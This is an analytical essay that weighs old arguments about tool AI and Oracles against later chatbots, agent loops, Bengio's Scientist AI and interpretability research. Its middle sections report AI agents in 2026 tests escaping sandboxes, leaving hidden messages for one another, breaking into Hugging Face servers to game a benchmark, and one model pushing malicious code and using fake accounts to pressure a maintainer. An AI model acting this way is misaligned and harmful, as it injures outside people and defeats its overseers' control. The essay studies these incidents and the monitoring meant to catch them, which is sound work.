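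On explanations, Yudkowsky pointed to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its full explanation for moving a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Telling the program to prefer plans that people understand creates new trouble. A commenter on Yudkowsky's draft idea imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and certain, and the patient gives up on life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

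That story needs a program that takes into account how people will react to its answer. Another commenter on the repost noticed that Karnofsky's predictor could be calculating either what would happen if people carried out the action or what would happen if the program *printed* it. Karnofsky never said which he meant. The trap for the patient exists only in the second case, but a predictor limited to the first would leave out an important fact, that people read its reports and respond to them.

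These are good criticisms of the code as a design, but they are weaker evidence that nobody could build a useful Oracle, because somebody might fill the four gaps in a way neither man had thought of. Karnofsky conceded in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply that AGI might well require a substantially different approach from normal software.

### How a chatbot fills the gaps

A language model has no list of actions. If *x* is your question and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability that the model gives that answer is

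P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model calculates a probability for every token that could come first. The software around it picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats for each later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens requires calculating 50 million probabilities, which is easy for a computer. The model never compares whole plans, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

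| Unexplained part | Karnofsky's program | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | A function turns the request into a scoring rule | No separate rule; the network learns from text and from people's ratings of its answers |
| How the world works | A formula for prediction that people wrote | Knowledge spread over billions of numbers, acquired by predicting text |
| Finding a good answer | Try every action | Write one token at a time, often after a long chain of thought |
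| Explaining the answer | Display the calculation | Write more text in the same way as the answer |

So a trained network fills all four gaps, and the boundaries Karnofsky drew between them have disappeared. This weakens his proposal most in the last row, where he wanted a display of the actual calculation. A chatbot's explanation is another answer, which may or may not match the calculation that produced the first one.

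In some other ways, the chatbot resembles what Karnofsky and Amodei had in mind. Tallinn's test for anyone who believed they had designed a safe Oracle was to ask what it would do with a *really* hard question, such as whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). He worried that the Oracle would grab more resources to find the answer, perhaps by turning the planet into computing material. A chatbot performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and its developers limit the number of tokens, so it stops at the limit whether or not it has found the answer. As long as it can't run other programs, it is doing the sort of plain calculation that Karnofsky described.

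Amodei suggested keeping an Oracle's memory as small as possible. Google Maps, for example, can work out a new route after you've driven a mile without remembering the one it gave you before. A system that forgets between questions would have less scope to steer people step by step. Yudkowsky replied that if you ask the AI to design a wing, wipe its memory, and then ask for the rest of the plane, whatever made it manipulate you the first time will make it do so again. Both men had a point. A basic chatbot starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, as Amodei wanted, but it is the same network every time, so wiping its memory doesn't remove a bad habit that comes from training.

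### Karnofsky's route

Karnofsky's prediction that people would get there by copying the human method of prediction deserves a separate score. He found the alternative, learning by trial and error, hard to imagine. A program can learn chess this way because its makers know the rules and can simulate the game. But he told Tallinn that to learn general intelligence, a program would seem to need "a perfect simulation of the entire real world". He also asked how a program could tell whether a change to itself was an improvement if its builders had not first worked out what intelligence is.

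The answer turned out to be surprisingly simple. Developers can score any change by the network's error in predicting the next token, which they can calculate without a theory of intelligence. They also didn't need to simulate the world, because people had already written so much about it. Reinforcement learning later added the kind of trial and error Karnofsky had in mind. His point that people had written the best chess programs themselves is also out of date, since DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in 2017 starting with only the rules.

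The claim about the route failed. It could still come true in a technical sense if the first AGI copied the brain's method, but the leading systems were developed differently. Two details hold up much better. Karnofsky gave his program a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process, and made prediction its central ability. Both match the first stage of a language model's training. But he expected the program to predict the consequences of actions, while language models learn to predict text, and any skill at forecasting consequences is a by-product.

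### Fifty years beyond Friendly AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine years after the meeting. At first it could only return text. In September 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, though by then many of them were using systems that could do more than answer questions.

Yudkowsky's 50 years start when somebody finishes Friendly AI, which hasn't happened. Even if MIRI had finished it on the evening of the meeting, his schedule would have put the Oracle in October 2063. If an Oracle is a program that understands ordinary English and gives useful answers on almost any subject, it arrived 41 years earlier, and before Friendly AI. The builders of the first chatbots also didn't need a goal-directed AI to help them. On this weak reading of the question, Amodei and Steinhardt were right that people could build such a machine, and Yudkowsky was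 wrong about the order and the reason.

The strong reading concerns the machine Yudkowsky had in mind, one as powerful as an AGI but without "goals and agency on any level". Nobody has shown a system that is far beyond human ability across the board and has no internal goal-directed reasoning. Tallinn argued to Karnofsky in May 2011 that either the Google Maps AGI is safe only because it falls well short of people in some crucial respect, or it merely seems safe because we picture it working on a narrow problem. The early chatbots fit the first description, since they made mistakes no competent person would make and could hardly carry out a long plan.

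Whether a chatbot has goals depends on what counts as a goal. Amodei found it hard to imagine any system that didn't consider alternatives, score them and choose. Yudkowsky agreed that this alone was harmless. For him, the test was whether the system scored *consequences*. A network that has only learned to predict text mostly doesn't, at least when choosing its output. It gives a token a high probability because that token is likely to come next, whatever the effect on the reader.

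Two things complicate this. First, people write with purposes, so a network that predicts their writing well probably has to represent those purposes somehow, and may end up imitating them. Second, reinforcement learning favours answers that have a certain effect on people when human raters give the score, and lines of thought that lead to a correct result when the score comes from checking solutions. Before his debate with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Today's reasoning models make his claim look more plausible than ChatGPT did in 2022, because they switch approaches when one isn't working and answer hard questions better as a result.

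Amodei replied that a system could be "agent-like" inside while doing little more at the top level than printing an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky said that having goals at a low level but not at a high level made no sense to him. A reasoning model working on a geometry problem looks a lot like Amodei's description, because it pursues the solution through many steps and stops once it has written it down. It is less clear whether all the goals it acquires in training are that short-lived.

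Yudkowsky's argument about the 50 years is also partly circular. A chatbot can write code for its successor using design goals supplied by a programmer. This seems to directly answer his question about where a goal-free system would get them. He could reply that a chatbot good enough to do serious design work must choose among paths by where they lead, and so isn't goal-free. But if helping with the design counts as proof of having goals, no evidence could show a goal-free system helping.

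Karnofsky's claim that a tool-like AGI is possible partly held, because a broad and useful question-answerer exists but nobody has built a tool-like AGI. His claim about the default is not yet testable because it concerns AGI, and what developers did with chatbots after 2022 is more relevant to it than the chatbots themselves. Yudkowsky's claim has already failed for the English-speaking system in Steinhardt's example, so it can now score "partly held" at best. It is not yet testable for the much stronger machine Yudkowsky meant. Steinhardt's middle position also partly held. He was right about the direction in which each of the others was wrong, but his logical formulas and database have little in common with the systems developers built.

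Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed less than it seemed. Karnofsky's machine was a planner, which Yudkowsky regarded as already "immensely goal-oriented" and therefore less interesting than a pure Oracle. Yudkowsky's 50-year figure referred to a machine that Karnofsky had not proposed.

### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build the strong kind of Oracle is "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It is the project of LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the project as an architectural bet that there should be less room for deception and power-seeking if growing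 ability goes into theories and well-judged probabilities.

By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* starts from these incidents. He and his colleagues attribute such behaviour to goals that developers never specified, which a model picks up by imitating people and learning to please its raters.

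In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proposed a three-stage system that changes both the data and the training.

1. Software rewrites the raw sources as statements and marks who said what. Suppose that a company announces that its product is safe. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the system records only that the company said so on a certain date. Whether the product *is* safe remains a separate question. In the same way, a text in which somebody wants power becomes evidence about that person instead of a pattern to copy.
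2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given a starting set of beliefs and all the recorded evidence. For a harder question, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges these and averages over them.
3. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It first asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm *H* would be with and without the release.

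The rule in the last stage is to withhold the answer if

log-odds(*H* | release) − log-odds(*H* | withhold) > *α*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and *α* is a threshold that people choose. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With natural logarithms the difference is about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would return nothing. The same check can apply to another AI's proposed action, such as installing a software patch. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) emphasised this use, in which Scientist AI watches the models that companies already run and blocks them when necessary.

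Above all, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that each adjustment to the network may depend on the fixed data and the starting beliefs, but never on what happened after somebody used an answer. This rules out learning from users' approval. It also deals with the ambiguity in Karnofsky's predictor. The Predictor may forecast the effects of publishing its own answer, because those effects are facts about the world like any others, but training never rewards it for causing them.

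Bengio and colleagues prove from this that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. They reason that a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a dangerous plan past the check. As a toy example, if a deception needed 100 answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each independently had a 50% chance of erring that way, all 100 would do so about once in 10³⁰ tries.

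But a neural network's answers are not independent. They all come from the same set of numbers, so a single learned tendency could shift thousands of answers at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that their kind of training does not favor such a tendency, so it could appear only by accident, and that such accidents are rare. This is plausible, but it is the assumption that most needs testing on a real network. Their paper is theoretical, and it lists requirements for the first stage without supplying a finished algorithm, although the rest of the argument depends on that stage. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It measures danger by what the evidence would lead one to expect, so it could miss a hazard that the data give no hint of.

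If the design works, Karnofsky will have been right that a powerful predictor need not want anything, and Yudkowsky's 50 years will look far too long. But the design already counts against Karnofsky's view that software would turn out this way by default, because Bengio and colleagues think it takes a new way of preparing data and a strict ban on the training methods that made chatbots popular. They also acknowledge that their guarantees would not stop anyone from using the finished Predictor as part of an agent, which Tallinn warned Karnofsky about in 2011.

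## Would question-answering systems be turned into agents?

On 13 May 2011, three days after his phone call with Karnofsky and Amodei, Tallinn warned that an Oracle that could work out how to improve itself but refrained from doing so would be inherently unstable. In the emails that he and Karnofsky published, he argued that somebody could connect the Oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, on purpose or through a bug. In his example, the Oracle only answers questions, but the master program keeps asking it which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

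Later that month he added a reason to expect somebody to do it. Groups with competing machines would want to cut the time each machine spent "waiting for next human interaction".

Karnofsky agreed that the master program would probably work, though he thought one that could only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. He also agreed that owners would feel the competitive pressure, but he thought it hardly mattered, because the first to switch on such a machine could take control of the world before the others caught up. He disagreed about what sensible people would do, writing that connecting your car to Google Maps as a "master" is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 22 June he argued more generally that software makes suggestions until people decide to connect it to something that acts, and that they don't do so "until they are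 very confident in the safety of doing so".

Yudkowsky disputed the evidence for this rule in his 2012 reply. Karnofsky had said that pretty much all software advises people, and Yudkowsky suggested looking for counterexamples. A computer moves data around in its memory without asking permission, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate how much software interacts with them because that is the software they mostly notice. He thought programmers have software consult a person only when the advice is worth the trouble, which it usually isn't. He added that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps. In 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

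Yudkowsky was right about software in general, but his examples are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's rule about caution. Engineers let a car adjust its own fuel mixture because they know quite precisely what can go wrong. Testing the rule required software whose behaviour was harder to predict, and in 2012 hardly any such software was useful enough to connect to anything.

### The loop around the model

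The wrapper that turns a language model into an agent is a loop. Write *h*₀ for the opening text, which contains the task and the available commands. At step *t* the model reads the record so far, *hₜ*, and writes *yₜ*, and the wrapper runs any command in it and collects the result, *oₜ*. The record then grows:

*hₜ*₊₁ = *hₜ* followed by *yₜ* followed by *oₜ*,

and the model reads the longer record. Suppose that you ask an agent to fix a fault in a program. The model's first command might open a file, its second might change a line, and its third might run the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the record, and the next thing the model writes is usually another attempt. The commands often run in a "sandbox", which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's code can do and whether it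 can affect anything outside.

The modern loop is about as simple as Tallinn's master program, but it doesn't contain the goal. Tallinn's program specified the goal as a quantity to maximise and used the Oracle only for predictions. In the modern loop, the user types the goal in ordinary language, and the model's output determines the next step and when to stop. Reading the loop's code can therefore show what the agent is able to access, but little about what it will try to do.

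The loop was also not enough by itself. Somebody tried it within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, by connecting the model to a computer's command line. In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI announced plugins that let it use outside services, and a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran the newer GPT-4 in a loop. These early agents tended to lose track of the task or repeat themselves. In a forum discussion that year about how to score Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's claims, one participant was tempted to call it a draw because the systems were so general and yet "extremely non-agentic". Another thought agents were clearly on the way, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

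A little arithmetic explains why the early agents were so poor. If each step goes right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps in a row go right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, an agent gets through a task of 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The length of task that it finishes half of the time is

*n* = log 0.5 / log *p*,

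which is about 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the formula is too pessimistic, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can turn a toy into something useful.

Developers got much of that gain through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which the model attempts from start to finish in a sandbox. The model gets better at checking its work, at trying something else when it is stuck, and at anything else that raises the score. While OpenAI was training one of its 2026 research models, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behavior.

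Tallinn's claim about the master program partly held. People did use a short program to turn question-answering systems into agents, as soon as the systems were good enough to make it worth trying. If he meant that the short program alone would produce a powerful agent, the claim did not hold for the models of 2023, which needed a lot of further training. Tallinn could fairly answer that he was talking about an Oracle far more capable than GPT-4, and that such an Oracle would not have needed the extra training.

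### How quickly people stopped approving each step

The usual measure of what agents can do is the length of the tasks they complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. That length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached 6 hours and 40 minutes by December 2026, but by then the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

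These are times for people, not for the agent, and they don't show whether anybody was watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is more useful for that. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which can ask for approval before each action or act without asking. New users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

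Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when it went wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise a programmer, but Karnofsky had in mind a stricter arrangement in which the user sees the plan and its consequences before anything happens.

By October, the British government's AI Security Institute had mentioned in passing that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision (AISI, 2026).

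Tallinn's claim about waiting time was right about the direction, though the figures can't separate the effect of rivalry between companies from that of users' impatience. He earns little credit over Karnofsky for this, because Karnofsky had agreed with him about the pressure. They disagreed about whether the pressure would matter. Karnofsky's reason for thinking it wouldn't has held up poorly so far, because no company has won outright. Several companies sell agents of similar ability, and each has to worry about how much work its customers can get done.

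### Why tools become agents

The fullest version of the economic argument comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he began in 2016. He borrowed a rule about computers called Amdahl's law. Suppose that a person's share of the time a job takes is *h*, and that the machine's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

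which can never be more than 1/*h*. If an agent works for 50 minutes and a person spends 10 minutes approving its steps, the job takes an hour. Make the agent ten times faster, and the job takes 15 minutes, of which the person accounts for two thirds. Removing the person at the start would have saved 10 minutes out of 60. Removing the person now makes the job three times as fast. So the better the AI gets, the more it costs to keep somebody in the loop, even if that person is exactly as useful as before.

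The person may also become less useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, he thought, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square were increasingly deciding games.

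His second argument is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. Such a system can decide which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to run an experiment, which improves its answers as well as its actions. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except report, in which case it is a tool.

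The proof is less conclusive than it looks. It requires an agent that has learned when not to act, as Gwern acknowledged, and learning this takes experience of situations in which acting is a mistake. It also compares agents with question-answering systems only on performance, so it doesn't show whether the extra performance is worth the extra risk. One critic replied that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, with the ability to act as a fairly thin layer on top. That is a reasonable description of how developers build these systems, but it doesn't refute Gwern's economic argument, because customers pay for the combination. A reader who worked in high-frequency trading made a better objection. Trading programs are among the most autonomous software in use, but their owners tightly restrict what they may do, so there are many possibilities between a program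 that only gives advice and one that acts without restrictions.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation for what happened next. It says companies try to make their AIs act as agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. Yudkowsky's 2012 rule that software asks for advice only when the advice is worth the trouble of getting it also held, and Gwern's arithmetic shows why that judgment changes as the software improves.

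*Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger route. A user asks a planning tool for the most effective way to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. Nobody has to program the tool to favor this plan, since an unbiased search for good plans would find it. Karnofsky's user could still refuse, but only by choosing a lower-ranked plan.

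Gwern at first thought the idea that a tool might develop its own goals was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent, although its makers had only trained it to predict text. He later compared agency to security holes in ordinary software, which appear by default and are hard to keep out. This claim goes further than his first argument, because it implies that a company could decide against building agents and still end up with something like one. The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. GPT-3 could imitate, for a few paragraphs, a person with a plan, but building a system that could carry out a plan took the loop and years of training.

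### What happens with a really hard question

A basic chatbot passes Tallinn's test of the really hard question because it stops at its token limit. But by 2026, people had stopped using basic chatbots for such questions.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that, in these equations, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent roughly a century.

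Karnofsky pictured a formula that takes in data and returns a prediction, but the Navier–Stokes run looked more like a large organisation. The run is reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI supplied the computers and chose the problem, so the agents had no need to take anything that wasn't theirs. Tallinn was worried about questions that are too hard to answer with the resources provided, a case OpenAI had run into two months earlier.

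The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve hidden text. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, agents that were stuck got around the restrictions of their test environment, reached the internet, and left messages for one another in a place nobody had set up for this purpose. Some then looked for the answers in the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data.

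The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. This is about as direct an answer to Tallinn's question as anyone could expect. When the agents couldn't solve a task, they reasoned at length and turned to increasingly risky methods.

Another detail is even closer to Tallinn's worry, expressed on the phone in 2011, that an Oracle would take over resources either to produce an answer or to "test its correctness". Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the marking program would also check *how* they had found the text. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so when the agents kept breaking into systems, in some cases for days, they were trying to secure marks they already had.

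### Did people wait until they were confident?

OpenAI's incident is awkward evidence about Karnofsky's rule because the company had not meant to give these agents internet access. It had tested the sandbox and believed that it worked, so in a narrow sense people were confident and turned out to be wrong. The company's conduct in the months before the incident is harder to defend. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet and using the improvised message board. The company opened a security investigation on 5 July, but the people leading it didn't know about the messages, and the tests resumed after repairs. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

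AISI's tests that month are a cleaner case. The institute was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network, and it gave them access to the real internet, partly so that they could download tools. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off to see the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

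In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's explanation of why its agents had internet access is the best evidence there is about Karnofsky's rule. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but as the models improved, "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. Karnofsky assumed that people would stop to decide whether they were confident enough when they connected a system to the world. But AISI had set up the connection for weaker models, and it put new models into the same setup without checking whether its confidence still held for them.

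Other companies had similar accidents in 2026, and the causes differ more than the headlines suggest.

| Who ran the tests | How the agents reached the internet | Did the testers intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got around the restrictions | No |
| Anthropic, four incidents | An outside partner's tests were wrongly configured | No |
| Meta | A testing error | No |
| AISI | The institute switched it on | Yes |

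Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four cases in the second row. Claude was falsely told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Tallinn had allowed for this in 2011, when he wrote that somebody might connect the master program "as a result of some bug". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American to lumping the incidents together. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

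It would be easier to be confident if you could ask a model whether it understood the limits of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried something similar in simulated copies of the AISI test. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even though, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results with models from other companies, but the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The model's answers would therefore have given a tester unjustified confidence about how it would behave.

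Karnofsky's rule had no exception for tests like these, although testers do take risks on purpose so that customers don't have to. AISI needed to know what the models could do at their worst, and it could hardly have found out without letting them act. But Karnofsky was relying on the rule to show that a dangerous system would stay harmless in the hands of competent people who meant well, and the people at AISI and OpenAI were among the most careful users these systems had.

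### Permissions and review

The best defence of Karnofsky is that most agents in ordinary use still work within limits. In the same February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic estimated that 80 percent of the actions taken through its developer interface came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, and few of those could have done much damage.

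The incidents offer some support for this defence. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these protections out of its internal test. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, mostly from testing and training, and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about.

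Karnofsky, though, described users who keep a system away from the world until they are very confident that it is safe. Today's users let it act before then and rely on permissions to limit the damage if they are wrong about its safety. This is often reasonable, and people treat new employees the same way, but it means his rule did not describe what people do with the AI they have.

His narrower prediction has a better chance of proving right. On 21 June 2011 he told Tallinn that developers would use an early AGI in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for improvements and considering them, and would be unlikely to give it an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world. The prediction is about AGI, so it can't be tested yet. Most companies still give their agents far less authority than that.

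Models are also doing more of the review that remains. Anthropic had 481 million records, which would take one person about 915 years to read at one a minute, day and night. The company used an automatic filter to reduce them to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. OpenAI uses models to check the actions of other models, and since July its monitoring system has paged engineers when it detects something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

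## Could people read a system's internal workings?

In 2013 Amodei expected people to have a more direct check than reviewing records of what an agent wrote and did. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for computer code that would help people cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the seed of a second AI, and its accompanying explanation is so hard to follow that people give up and run the code anyway. Amodei asked whether "tools for printing out internal state" would expose the real plan. In MIRI's published transcript, Yudkowsky answers that the printout might label the second AI the "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

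Amodei objected that at some point the AI's predictions with the extra component would diverge from its predictions without it, and a printout of the predictions would reveal the plan. Yudkowsky thought even this could fail, for example if somebody had stopped the AI from forecasting more than a year ahead, believing this would keep it from making long-term plans.

Yudkowsky admitted that easier transparency could make Friendly AI easier, which led Amodei to call transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. Karnofsky asked both how hard transparency would be and how interested people would be in it by default. The two questions need separate scores because reading a system could be easy but interest no one, or remain hard despite a great deal of effort.

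Amodei and Steinhardt's entry in MIRI's summary, "should not be too hard", can be read weakly, to mean that researchers can look inside an AI and learn something useful, or strongly, to mean that they can do so reliably enough to catch a plan like the one in the malaria story. Amodei didn't claim that every part of an AI would be readable. Earlier in the meeting he had said that nobody could understand exactly what the vision systems of the day were doing internally, though he doubted that this made them dangerous.

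Yudkowsky, who was less hopeful, imagined picking one of an AI's millions of goals at random and finding gibberish. In his scenario, an English translation would run to five pages, because the AI would have to explain every concept involved.

### Why a neural network is hard to read

A neural network's internal state turned out to be easy to print out. For every token, the network calculates long lists of numbers, each the activity of one unit, or "neuron", and a developer can save them all. But nobody assigned meanings to the neurons, so the printout doesn't show what each number represents.

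Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. As Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, and others found some neurons like this in image-recognition networks between 2014 and 2020. One responded to cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. When Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, it found a few more, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

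The main cause seems to be "superposition". A network can express more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many neurons. Suppose that a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It could use the patterns

Texas = (1, 0), jazz = (−0.5, 0.87), anger = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are three arrows pointing in evenly spaced directions. The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so its activity alone tells you little. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If jazz and anger are both present, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), which doesn't look like either of them. With more neurons, there is less interference. Two random directions among 10,000 neurons typically overlap by about 1 percent, which leaves room for far more than 10,000 concepts.

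### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activities *h* and rewrites it as a sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make

(copying error)² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

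as small as possible. The second term makes it costly to use many features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each list with a few features out of a very large stock. Researchers choose *λ* to set the balance between accuracy and brevity. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at passages where the feature is active and works out what they have in common.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One responded to hedging or hesitating, and another to genres of music that express discontent. When researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. These results count against Yudkowsky's guess that a random sample from inside an AI would be gibberish, although he was talking about goals and about a much more powerful system. But Amodei thinks that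 even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 percent of them.

Readable labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, yet in many settings its features and a trained model's got similar scores for how well labels explained them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew in advance, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. The method may do better on real models, but nobody knows a real model's true features to check against.

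### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features shows which concepts are present, but a plan also depends on how those concepts lead to one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The researchers first built a stand-in for the model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an "attribution graph", whose points are features and whose arrows show how much each active feature contributed to the next. The graph also includes whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce, marked as unexplained error. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers kept only the parts of the graph that matter most for the answer.

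Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained both routes:

1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital.
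3. The Texas and capital features together activated features that favour the word "Austin".
4. A direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin, without going through Texas.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it against the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

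Teams from several organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. But the method works much less often than the example suggests. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they uncovered only a small part of what the model was doing. They also warned that in a safety audit, the method would very likely miss the calculation that mattered.

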